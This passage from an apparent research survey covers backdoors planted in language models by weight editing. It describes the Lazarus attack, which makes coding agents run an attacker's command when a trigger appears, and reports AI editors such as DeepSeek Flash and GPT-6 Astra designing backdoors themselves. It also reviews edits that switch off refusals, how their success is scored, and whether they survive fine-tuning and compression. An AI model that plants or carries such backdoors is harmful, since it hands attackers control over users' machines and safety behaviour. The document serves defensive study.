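| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

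The extra examples did little to raise the attack's success rate on the 8-billion-parameter model, but they cut the edit's effect on ordinary predictions roughly eightfold. On the 27-billion-parameter model, that effect was already small without them, and they mainly raised the success rate. The attack also worked on a third model, Gemma-4-31B.

The attack used more data than the 23 examples that set the new weights. Zeng and colleagues first chose the neurons using a much larger set of trigger-free examples, and they used another set to pick the best of 18 versions of each edit.

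They also scored these tests on recorded runs, checking whether the model would predict each token of the command at the right point. They separately let the edited 8B model write freely, and it produced the command in 98.7% to 98.9% of triggered runs, so the recorded tests seem to have been accurate for this model. The main tests had found no accidental activations, but in the free-writing check, one of the two edits produced the command in 0.14% of trigger-free runs, about 3 of 2,169.

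A common trigger makes it harder to tell what the neurons have learned to detect. The triggers in the table were ordinary strings that appeared in about half of the agent's runs. The text before the string partly predicted whether it would appear, so the neurons may respond partly to the kind of task. Tests on runs without the trigger also give little evidence of how the neurons respond to strings that nearly match it.

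The edit seems to have done little damage to the 27B model's general ability. On a test of 88 command-line tasks, the original completed 41 and the two edited versions completed 37 each. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

**The format of the command also matters.** Agent programs expect commands in different formats and ignore those they cannot parse. Zeng and colleagues fitted one edit of 60 neurons to 15 formats and tested it in three agent programs. The edited model produced the complete, correctly formatted command in 74.8% and 26.2% of tests with two programs whose formats were among the 15, and in 40.0% with a program whose format was not. In most of the failures with the 26.2% program, the command was right but the surrounding punctuation was wrong. Reliability may therefore fall well below the 98.8% figure when the attacker doesn't know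 which program the victim uses.

### Why the harm depends on the agent's permissions

The number of edited neurons limits the length of the command but barely limits the harm it can do, because a short command can download a longer program from the attacker and run it. That program can do anything the agent's account can do, so the attacker no longer needs the backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues say that backdooring an agent with access to the internet and to its user's files and passwords is like giving the attacker a remote login as that user. They note that two popular agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, allow this much access by default. The same edited model would do far less harm in an isolated environment with no network connection or passwords. In an ordinary chatbot, the command would appear as text but would not run.

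### An AI system found the idea behind Lazarus

In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, discovered that an attacker could edit dormant neurons separately and chain them to produce a command. The agent also developed an early version of the attack. Zeng and colleagues describe the discovery as autonomous, but they also call it a "targeted use" of the agent, so people had presumably directed it to the problem. The researchers then spent months working out the theory, testing the attack on more models and developing ways to detect it.

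### A cheap model that tests its own edits

In two other studies from November 2026, language models were asked to design complete backdoors. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the editor was DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive model. It received a small language model, a few hundred labelled reviews and a plain description of the backdoor. The backdoor was meant to make the small model call positive reviews negative when a particular symbol followed the prompt. DeepSeek Flash could inspect the weights, run the small model on examples and do linear algebra, but it had no training tools and no advice on which layer to edit or how to edit it.

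Liu and colleagues ran 18 sessions on three models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. The edited models averaged an ASR of 99.2%, compared with at most 5.1% for the unedited ones. A session took about 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74 in fees for the editor. General ability changed little on average, although one model lost 6.25 percentage points on a mathematics test.

The editor chose a rank-one update in 17 sessions and worked in the last block in 17, and in every session it did at least one of the two. It rewired a single neuron only once. That edit changed 6,144 parameters, or 0.0005% of the model, and was the most selective of all. Its attack success rate was at least 99.8%, and errors on near-miss triggers rose by no more than 0.05 percentage points. We would expect this selectivity from an edit with a threshold, but one session is too few to show that single-neuron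 edits are generally better.

In the near-miss tests, Liu and colleagues placed the symbol inside the review, doubled it, or added something after it. For each session, they recorded the largest increase in errors across these variants. They also tested each edit on a kind of review the editor had not worked with. Each row of the table gives averages over nine sessions.

| Reviews used for editing | Reviews used for testing | ASR | Largest rise in near-miss errors (points) |
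|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Films | 98.6% | 3.7 |
| Films | Businesses | 98.1% | 3.1 |
| Businesses | Businesses | 99.8% | 3.6 |
| Businesses | Films | 97.0% | 9.9 |

The business reviews were shorter and more uniform, so the editor probably had less varied text to distinguish from the trigger. In the worst case, a near-miss trigger raised errors on film reviews by 17 points. An attacker who tests a backdoor on one narrow kind of text could easily overestimate its precision.

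Overall accuracy can also hide this problem. After one edit, a near-miss trigger made the model label 7.5% more positive reviews as negative. Yet accuracy with that trigger rose by 5.4 points, because the same shift made the model correctly label many negative reviews it had previously called positive. Liu and colleagues found this by counting the two kinds of error separately.

The editor's first attempts were much worse, raising near-miss errors by an average of 25 to 55 points, depending on the model. The editor usually found the problem by testing, changed the edit and tried again. About 39% of its attempts at linear algebra failed, mostly because of ordinary coding mistakes, and it recovered from these too.

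### Five editors that could not run the model

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave their editors a harder job. The editors could read and change the weights but could not run the model, see examples of its task or test their edits. Two of the three targets were image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs. The third was a language model with half a billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to sort news articles. The backdoor was meant to make this model label articles as sport.

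| Editor | Digits: ASR | Photographs: ASR | Photographs: clean accuracy | News: ASR | News: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 1.3% | 92.0% | 0.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 90.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 83.5% | 0.9% | 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 85.8% | 0.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 69.5% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.3% | 91.6% | 1.0% | 94.8% |

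Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three. It changed six numbers in the digit classifier and 0.02% of the weights in the news model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed fewer weights in the photograph classifier than any other successful editor but damaged its accuracy the most.

The table describes the edited models that Wang and colleagues had available, so we can't use it to estimate how often an editor would succeed or refuse if someone repeated the request. They also measured false activations only on inputs without the trigger. The edited news model wrongly labelled 0.95% of these inputs as sport, compared with 0.70% before the edit, but this does not show how it would respond to text that nearly matches the trigger.

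DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed on the news model here, but a version of it made the edits in Liu and colleagues' 18 successful sessions. Although the tasks and target models were different, the most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues let it run the target model and test its edits. A real attacker with the checkpoint can do that too, so their set-up is probably more realistic.

### What skill does an attacker still need?

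An attacker no longer seems to need to understand model editing to install a simple backdoor in a small classifier. Previously, even with public code libraries, someone had to choose a layer and adapt the method to the model. Liu and colleagues' editor did both by trial and error.

The researchers still decided what counted as a good backdoor. They supplied the near-miss tests and required each edit to pass a hidden check before the editor could submit it. Someone who asked only for a high ASR might have accepted one of the early versions, which activated on many near-miss triggers. Knowing what to test is still useful, though an AI system could probably help with that too.

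Both studies used small models and classification tasks, in which the edit only has to change one label. Neither tried to switch off refusals or make an agent issue a command. Liu and colleagues also didn't run BadEdit or another human-designed method under the same conditions, so we don't know whether the AI-designed edits were better or worse. Lazarus is the closest evidence for a harder target, but a team of specialists worked on it for months after the AI system had found the main idea. They spent much of that time on theory, defences and tests on several models, which an attacker with one target could skip.

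## How attack success is scored and why scores disagree

Researchers can score a label by checking whether it matches the attacker's choice, but their methods for scoring free-text replies to harmful requests measure different things. Two scorers gave the same 100 replies from one edited model success rates of 94% and 2%.

### What each scorer counts

The simplest way to score free text is to search for refusal phrases and count every reply without one as a success. This method can fail badly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and sent them to three models. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that rated the usefulness of the replies gave 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into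 English.

The response-type classifier that JailbreakEdit's developers used counts replies that follow the instruction, without relying on particular phrases. But the version in *SAFETYEDIT* takes only the reply as input, so it cannot detect whether a helpful-looking answer is relevant to the request.

Llama Guard labels a reply safe or unsafe, which is closer to what a defender cares about. But a reply can contain harmful material without helping with the request, and a useful answer to a mildly worded request may contain nothing the classifier would label unsafe.

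StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tries to measure usefulness to the person asking. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. The score is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $s$ is specificity and $c$ is convincingness. A refusal scores 0, and a reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. Researchers usually report the mean multiplied by 100, which is not a success rate. A mean of 50 could come from perfect answers to half of the requests or from mediocre answers to all of them.

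A convincing answer can be wrong. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) replaces the rating for convincingness with one for correctness. This suits dangerous technical subjects better, but the judge has to know the right answer.

The strictest scoring methods test whether the reply completed the specific task. A judge can give a yes-or-no verdict or use a checklist based on the request and written before anyone has seen a reply.

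Souly and colleagues compared several automated scorers with human ratings of 1,361 replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Keyword matching overestimated success by 0.48 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreak methods was negatively correlated with the human ranking. The StrongREJECT scorer overestimated success by 0.01 and ranked the methods much as people did.

### The same replies scored five ways

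*SAFETYEDIT* applies five scorers to the same replies from Llama-3.1-8B, so differences between the rows below come from the scorers alone. The replies respond to the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. The edited models received the trigger and the unedited model did not.

| Scorer | Unedited | JailbreakEdit | DualEdit | SteerEdit | SafetyEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response type: follows the instruction | 2% | 94% | 85% | 60% | 80% |
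| Llama Guard: unsafe | 5% | 50% | 72% | 73% | 89% |
| StrongREJECT, mean out of 100 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 47.9 | 63.8 | 77.5 |
| Checklist, mean share met | 2.0% | 0.4% | 9.3% | 20.0% | 29.4% |
| Task completed | 5% | 2% | 25% | 50% | 69% |

JailbreakEdit ranks first among the edits when scored by response type, but last on every other measure. It was no more useful to an attacker than the unedited model, as measured by StrongREJECT and task completion.

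Much of this gap comes from fluent replies that don't do what the prompt asked. When asked for a defamatory article, the JailbreakEdit model listed online tutorials for a machine-learning library. The reply contained no refusal and looked like an answer, so the response-type classifier counted it as a successful attack. Llama Guard correctly labelled it safe, but made a similar mistake by labelling a DualEdit reply unsafe when the model had answered a request for a hateful blog post with general advice on writing blog posts.

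Damage to this particular model may explain part of JailbreakEdit's poor result. The SafetyEdit paper reports results for JailbreakEdit on four models. On the two where its StrongREJECT scores were lowest (3.4 and 5.0), it also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 8.5 and 15.8 percentage points. On the other two, it scored 11.2 and 25.0 on StrongREJECT and lowered MMLU scores by at most 0.2 points. Better tuning might therefore have narrowed the gap, although even 25.0 is low for a model that the response-type classifier scored at 83%.

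Which method looks best overall also depends on the scorer. Across four models and three groups of requests, SafetyEdit had the highest StrongREJECT score in all 12 comparisons and the highest Llama Guard rate in 11, but the highest response-type rate in only two. Pooling request sets also hides some exceptions. One of SafetyEdit's 12 StrongREJECT wins combines three request sets on Qwen3-8B, and DualEdit scored higher on two of them.

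The StrongREJECT and task-completion results better indicate what an attacker would gain. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

### The rates that belong beside a success rate

An edit may make a model less safe on every input, so a high rate with the trigger is not enough to show that the edit installed a backdoor. SafetyEdit's developers rebuilt SteerEdit, and on Llama-3-8B their version had the highest response-type rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. But the edited model also complied with many of those requests without the trigger.

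| Version | With trigger | Without trigger | Effect of the trigger (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.0% | 2.1% | |
| JailbreakEdit | 31.9% | 2.6% | 30.4 |
| DualEdit | 66.0% | 2.1% | 65.0 |
| SteerEdit, rebuilt | 75.9% | 24.6% | 52.4 |
| SafetyEdit | 67.0% | 3.7% | 64.4 |

The last column is the difference between the edited model's two rates, minus the same difference for the unedited model. By this measure, SteerEdit drops from first place to third. The measure cannot replace the two rates, because 52.4 points looks impressive even though the edited model now answers about a quarter of harmful requests without the trigger.

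The untriggered rate is hard to interpret without the unedited model's rate. SafetyEdit's version of Llama-3-8B complied with 22.8% of the DAN requests without the trigger, but the unedited model already complied with 20.5%. The edit therefore added only about 2 points, even though the 22.8% is close to SteerEdit's 24.6% on HarmBench.

The rebuilt SteerEdit also shows how much scores depend on the choice of requests. Its strength setting came from tests on 288 StrongREJECT requests, where its mean StrongREJECT score without the trigger was only 2.4, compared with 0.35 for the unedited model. Anyone who tested it only on those requests would have concluded that the backdoor stayed dormant. The leak could be a fault of the reconstruction, but SteerEdit's developers might not have seen it, because they also used a filtered set of StrongREJECT requests.

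The edited and unedited models should also get the same number of attempts per request, because extra attempts can raise the measured success rate even without an edit. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. If $p$ is 1%, this is about 63% for 100 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak or edit. With one attempt per request, none of their three scorers counted a success. With 100 attempts per request, keyword matching counted a success on every request, and the usefulness judge on half of them. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

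### Errors by automated judges

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's mistakes distort a success rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%. If the judge's true positive rate $t$ is 0.9 and its false positive rate $f$ is 0.3 on the first model, the measured rate is 60%. If $t$ is 0.76 and $f$ is 0.16 on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The first model looks much more vulnerable, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss only attacks through prompts, not attacks on weights, but the formula holds for any yes-or-no judge.

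Editing a model changes the kind of text it writes, which affects how accurately attacks are scored. An unedited model mostly refuses, and refusals are easy to recognise. Edited models also produce fluent but irrelevant answers, which are harder to recognise as failures. If we take the task-completion results as correct, Llama Guard counted about half of JailbreakEdit's failures as successes, but at most about 5% of the unedited model's. Subtracting the unedited model's success rate from the edited model's would therefore not remove the error.

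Better judges exist, but they also make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges, but not Llama Guard, on two sets of human-labelled replies. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores each one, did best, with 92.3% and 95.2%. The JailbreakBench judge agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but about 35% of the replies it marked as successes were failures. That set contained no refusals, so it is reasonably similar to an edited model's output.

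LLM judges can also refuse to grade a reply, as GPT-4o-mini did with some harmful replies in preliminary tests for *SAFETYEDIT*. If researchers drop those replies, they may remove the most harmful ones from the results, and methods that produce more of them will have more replies removed.

Short outputs can also distort scores. The attack tests in *SAFETYEDIT* stopped every reply after 192 tokens, or roughly 140 words. Some complete answers need more space, which may partly explain why SafetyEdit met only 29.4% of checklist items while completing 69% of tasks. The tests would also miss any safety fallback after the cutoff.

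Small test sets make scores imprecise even if the judge is perfect. With 100 requests, a measured rate of 69% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and with 32 requests, a rate of 31% has a margin of about 16. Sets this small can show large effects, such as the effect of moving SafetyEdit's trigger to the start of the prompt. They are too small to show whether DualEdit or SteerEdit scores higher on the Llama Guard row above, where the two differ by one reply.

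### Does training beat editing?

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *bi-GRPO*, argue that training produces better jailbreak backdoors than editing. In their reinforcement learning method, the model answers each harmful request with and without the trigger. The reward is highest when Llama Guard labels the triggered reply unsafe and the untriggered one safe. Longer triggered replies and shorter untriggered ones also increase the reward.

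They compared it with JailbreakEdit on Llama-2-7B, using five sets of requests. Each cell gives the lowest and highest rates across the sets.

| Method | Llama Guard, with trigger | Llama Guard, without | Response type, with trigger | Response type, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakEdit | 27.7–66.8% | 0.0–5.5% | 37.1–51.8% | 0.0–14.6% |
| bi-GRPO | 98.8–99.7% | 0.2–12.1% | 88.7–96.4% | 0.3–15.5% |

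The Llama Guard columns favour bi-GRPO because Llama Guard also supplied its training reward. A model trained this way may learn to produce text that the classifier labels unsafe, whether or not that text is useful to anyone. But bi-GRPO also scored highest by a wide margin on the response-type classifier, which was not used in its training.

Ji and colleagues also asked five people to compare four methods' replies to 100 requests and choose the most useful reply to each. bi-GRPO's reply won the majority vote for 75% of the requests and JailbreakEdit's for 22%. GPT-4's choices were similar. Because the voters only compared replies, the winning reply may not have been useful in itself. The reward for length may also have helped bi-GRPO if the voters preferred longer answers. The votes are still the best evidence that bi-GRPO's advantage extends to usefulness.

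The vote also included a Llama 2 model with a backdoor from poisoned training data. Its triggered replies were often extremely short, sometimes a single word. Its response-type rates were between 85% and 95%, but it did not win the human vote on any request, which is another reason to test usefulness separately.

That model's results also showed a flaw in using Llama Guard as a scorer. Without the trigger, only 17.4% of the model's replies to the StrongREJECT requests contained any text, yet Llama Guard labelled 72.2% of the replies unsafe. If both figures cover the same replies, as the paper's definitions imply, more than half of the replies were empty and still labelled unsafe. Llama Guard's input here included the request as well as the reply, so its labels may have been based on the request.

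One argument in defense of editing is that JailbreakEdit did worse in this comparison than in its developers' own tests. Ji and colleagues used the released code with 16 openings and got response-type rates between 44% and 52% on three request sets, while the developers reported 69% to 75% on sets with the same names. Using the developers' figures would narrow the gap but not close it.

JailbreakEdit is also no longer the best edit to compare with. Ji and colleagues argue that editing generalises poorly because it relies on fixed phrases chosen in advance, and JailbreakEdit's success varied widely between types of harm. bi-GRPO, trained only on requests about non-violent crime, exceeded 96% in nearly all of ten categories. But the argument applies less clearly to SteerEdit and SafetyEdit, which target internal states instead of phrases. Scored by Llama Guard, SafetyEdit's success rates on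 HarmBench and JailbreakBench were between 80% and 93% across its four main models.

SafetyEdit still looks weaker on the request sets that the two papers seem to share. Llama Guard labelled 57%, 39% and 75% of SafetyEdit's triggered replies on Llama-3.1-8B unsafe, compared with over 99% of bi-GRPO's on each set. However, the models differ, and bi-GRPO's replies could run to 1,024 tokens. The 39% also understates how useful SafetyEdit's replies were, since their mean StrongREJECT score on that set was 60.9. Many of those requests apparently have useful answers that Llama Guard labels safe, so a rate of nearly 100% seems partly due to the training reward.

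Training probably produces a more reliable backdoor than editing when the attacker has the hardware, because it can optimise whole replies, while JailbreakEdit and DualEdit mainly adjust how replies begin. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with bi-GRPO took four data-centre GPUs. The size of the gap between training and the best edits is unknown, since neither paper tests bi-GRPO against DualEdit, SteerEdit or SafetyEdit on the same model with the same scorer.

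### What to ask for before believing a success rate

For an edit that is supposed to switch off refusals, a reader should look for:

- Rates with and without the trigger, for both the edited and the unedited model, on the same requests and with the same number of attempts. Near-miss triggers need a rate of their own.
- The share of requests that the model answers harmfully with the trigger and safely without it. Ji and colleagues report this as a combined success rate, and a model that has simply become unsafe cannot score well on it.
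- A score for usefulness or task completion, from a judge that read the request and played no part in building the edit.
- Human labels for a sample of replies from each method, with the judge's false positives and missed successes counted separately for each.
- The number of requests, the maximum reply length, and the number of replies that the judge failed to score.
- For any rebuilt rival, the figure that its own developers reported on the same model, if there is one.

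## What editing costs the model and whether edits survive later changes

An attacker who releases an edited model needs its other behaviour to stay intact so that people will use it. The backdoor also has to keep working if users fine-tune the model, compress it or merge it with another.

### How an edit disturbs the rest of the model

Besides changing the outputs for similar keys, an edit can make the weights larger. Write the ROME update as $\Delta = rw^\top$, where $r$ is the gap between the wanted and current outputs and $w$ is the scaled row vector. The formula sets $w^\top k_* = 1$, which puts a lower limit on the size of the update:

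$$\|\Delta\| = \|r\|\,\|w\| \ge \frac{\|r\|}{\|k_*\|}$$

A large gap or a short key therefore forces a large change. Protecting ordinary keys can make the change much larger than this minimum. Suppose $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and the new key is $(1, 0.1)$. Then $w$ is $(0.5, 5)$, about five times the minimum length. This update has half the effect on the common key $(1, 0)$ that an update ignoring $C$ would have, but its effect on the rare key $(0, 1)$ is five times the effect intended for the new key.

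The effects of repeated edits accumulate. If $N$ edits of similar size push the output for an ordinary key in unrelated directions, the total movement grows roughly with $\sqrt{N}$, so 10,000 edits move it about 100 times as far as one. If they all push in the same direction, the movement grows in proportion to $N$. The protection can also become outdated, because $C$ is usually computed from the original model, and editing one layer changes the keys that reach the layers above it.

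### What thousands of fact edits did

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that changing even a few parameters could significantly harm abilities such as summarisation and question answering. Repeated edits made the damage worse because overfitting to the new facts accumulated. Liu and colleagues, who had DeepSeek Flash design backdoors, cite two more studies from 2024. Yang and colleagues (not the developers of JEST or FisherEdit) found that a model could lose its ability to predict ordinary text after a few updates. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found both gradual and catastrophic forgetting when they made many edits. According to *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), most methods preserved Llama-2-7B's general abilities after fewer than 20 edits, but 10,000 edits in sequence ruined the models tested.

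Later methods restrict the weight change itself. AlphaEdit does this with its projection. RECT, which Gu and colleagues proposed, computes the usual update but applies only the entries that are largest relative to the original weights. In the version that *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes, RECT keeps 40% of them. PRUNE limits the update's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. If a singular value $\sigma$ of the update exceeds the largest one in the original matrix, $\sigma_{\max}$, PRUNE replaces it with

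$$\log\sigma - \log\sigma_{\max} + \sigma_{\max}$$

For example, if $\sigma_{\max}$ is 10, PRUNE shrinks a value of 100 to about 12.3. It does not change values below $\sigma_{\max}$, so it matters most for large batches and long series of edits.

### Why one backdoor usually does less damage

Installing a backdoor takes far fewer changes than editing in a large set of facts. BadEdit's 15 triggered examples share one trigger and one target, whereas 10,000 facts have different subjects and many answers. If the trigger is rare, ordinary text also seldom produces a similar key.

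Factors other than the number of edits also matter. One MEGen backdoor lowered Baichuan2's clean accuracy by 19 points, and DualEdit lowered two newer models' scores by 6 to 7 points on their worst test. The size and location of the change may also affect the loss. In Liu and colleagues' study, one session on Qwen3.5-0.8B made its final edit in a middle block. That edit changed the matrix by 7.56% of its original size, compared with 0.91% to 2.74% in the other sessions on the same model, and it caused the largest loss in mathematics, 6.25 points. One session is not enough to separate the effect of size from that of location.

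### What average scores miss

A benchmark's accuracy is an average over its questions. If an edit changes the answers to a share $p$ of them, the score can change by at most $p$. If the trigger is rare and never appears in the test, $p$ may be zero.

Overall accuracy can stay nearly the same even when answers change, because opposite errors can cancel out, as they did in Liu and colleagues' near-miss tests. This also happened when they tested edited Llama-3.2-1B models on ordinary reviews from a source the editor had not worked with. The error rate rose by 0.73 points on positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points on negative ones. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, although an average of 46.5 predictions changed in each set of about 4,000 reviews.

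Scoring that requires a particular answer format can also exaggerate the damage. Edited versions of SmolLM3-3B lost 2.41 points on a mathematics test scored this way, but only 0.20 points when the scorer accepted other formats. Of the 260 answers that became wrong under the strict scoring, 208 still contained the right number.

General benchmarks can miss an edit's side effects that more targeted tests detect. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) made five successive ROME edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its scores on four general tests changed by at most 2.9 points. In a separate test of whether edits left unrelated knowledge unchanged, the same model scored only 41.7% with ROME and 36.8% with MEMIT.

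### Do edited facts survive fine-tuning?

Edited facts often fade with further training, but how much they fade varies greatly between models. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts into three models and then trained the models on commonsense questions. They used both full fine-tuning and low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which, like QLoRA, trains only small added matrices. The table gives the success rate for 100 edited facts from a question-answering dataset.

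| Model | Editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

After full fine-tuning, only about a quarter of the original success rate remained on Llama 2, but nearly all of it remained on GPT-J, where LoRA did more harm than full fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's facts are fragile because it stores them in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, so later training can overwrite those directions without hurting its own objective. This may be part of the reason, but it does not explain why MEMIT's facts also faded on Llama 2.

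These rates don't show how many individual edits started or stopped working. When Cheng and colleagues edited 1,000 facts into GPT2-XL with MEMIT, full fine-tuning raised the success rate from 77.9% to 81.2%, so some failed edits must have started working. They also counted the successful edits that later failed, but some of these counts conflict with their success rates. For 10,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-J, they report that LoRA made 22% of the successful edits fail but lowered the success rate by only 4.8 points. That is impossible if both figures use the same test, because the rate started at 99.1% and there were too few failed edits to make up the difference by starting to work.

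The LoRA results show that an edit can stop working even if the edited weights don't change. LoRA adds matrices that can change the keys reaching those weights or outweigh their effect. In another of Cheng and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, training only the layers that AlphaEdit had not edited cut success on 1,000 facts from 100% to 60.3%.

*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compared edited facts with facts that GPT2-XL had learned in its original training. Editing reduced the share of original facts the model could recall from 100% to about 80%, and further training barely changed that share. Such training weakened the edited facts much more on most kinds of data. In one example, a ROME edit gave "Apple" a 99.2% probability as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. After 1.2 passes of training on ordinary web text, that probability was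 4.9%, and the model favoured Intel instead of returning to the correct answer, Microsoft.

Wen and Zhang suggest that original facts last longer than edited ones because the model learned them from many different phrasings and stored them across more layers. In their tests, an edit to one layer survived worst when they trained that layer and its neighbours. When they trained only the last eight of the 48 blocks, edited facts lasted about as well as original ones.

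### Do rare triggers protect edited backdoors?

A rare trigger may protect a backdoor because, as suggested for BadEdit, clean training text barely overlaps with it. With plain gradient descent, fine-tuning adds $-\eta\sum_i e_ix_i^\top$ to the edited matrix. Here $x_i$ is a key from the training text, $e_i$ is the error at the layer's output and $\eta$ is the step size. The output for the trigger's key $k$ then changes by

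$$-\eta\sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top k)$$

If $k$ overlaps with none of the training keys, this is zero.

However, the argument covers only one matrix. Training also changes the earlier layers that produce $k$ and the later layers that process the matrix's output. Many training set-ups also shrink all the weights slightly at each step, regardless of the data.

BadEdit's and MEGen's backdoors survived clean fine-tuning, as this explanation would predict. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) calls BadEdit robust to later fine-tuning, but BadEdit's developers tested this only on GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

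Wen and Zhang's results count against the explanation. They removed every training text that contained a content word from the edited prompts or the correct answers, but the edited facts still faded, so avoiding those words was not enough to protect the edits. This does not settle the question for backdoors, because a meaningless trigger probably produces a key less like those of ordinary text than the name of a real product does.

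Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether backdoors survive later fine-tuning. They installed some backdoors with BadEdit and others by training on poisoned reviews that contained rare tokens. They then trained the models on clean film reviews, and afterwards on code and mathematics with some clean reviews mixed in. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at each stage for BadEdit, and at the first two stages for the poisoned models.

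| Model | BadEdit, at release | After clean reviews | After code and mathematics | Poisoning, at release | After clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 69% | 48% | 51% | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 54% | 52% | 46% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49% | 53% | 55% | 87% | 4% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that BadEdit's backdoors persist well but are too weak to be very useful in practice. Even the persistence is doubtful, because the task has only two labels and they don't report how often the model outputs the target label without the trigger. If the test included both positive and negative reviews, a steady 50% success rate could mean either that the backdoor survived or that it never worked.

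The poisoned models give clearer evidence. Their triggers were also rare, but training on clean reviews almost completely removed two of the three backdoors, so a rare trigger alone does not make a backdoor last. A rare trigger may help an edited backdoor more, because an edit can place its change in directions that clean text hardly uses, while ordinary training may spread the change more widely. The BadEdit results are too weak to settle this.

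P-Trojan, the most durable backdoor in Cui and colleagues' tests, is installed by training rather than editing. They search for trigger tokens that make the backdoor and the clean task require similar changes to the model, so that further clean training tends to reinforce the backdoor. Its ASR stayed at 99% or 100% after both rounds of training on all three models. When they left the clean reviews out of the second round on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ASR fell to 67%, which supports their explanation.

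### Quantisation and pruning

Many people compress a model before running it. Quantisation methods such as AWQ and GPTQ store each weight at lower precision, with only 16 possible levels at 4 bits, and pruning methods such as SparseGPT set some weights to zero. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) edited 50 facts at a time into Llama-3-8B with MEMIT and then compressed the model.

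| Compression after editing | Edit success | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 61% |
| 8-bit, AWQ or GPTQ | 94% | 61% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 93% | 59% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 84% | 59% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 83% | 50% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 35% | 46% |
| SparseGPT, 25% of weights removed | 87% | 60% |
| SparseGPT, 45% removed | 62% | 53% |
| SparseGPT, 55% removed | 28% | 43% |

Mild compression left most edits working. The rise from 89% to 94% at 8 bits is probably noise, since 8-bit storage hardly changes the weights. The differences at 4 bits may therefore not mean much either. Rounding can erase a small change to a single weight, but each output adds up thousands of weights, and the rounding errors partly cancel. Stronger compression destroyed many edits but also made the model noticeably worse. At 3 bits, the compression methods AWQ and GPTQ gave fairly similar MMLU scores but very different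 edit success.

These results are for edited facts, and comparable tests of edited backdoors seem scarce. A backdoor that flips one label might still work after losing part of its effect, as long as the attacker's label stays more likely than the other. Lazarus could be more fragile because it has to produce an exact command.

### Merging

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. If one model has an edit $\Delta$ and the other is a related model without it, the merged matrix contains $\Delta/2$, so the trigger produces roughly half the intended change at that layer. The backdoor survives only if the later layers still respond to this smaller change.

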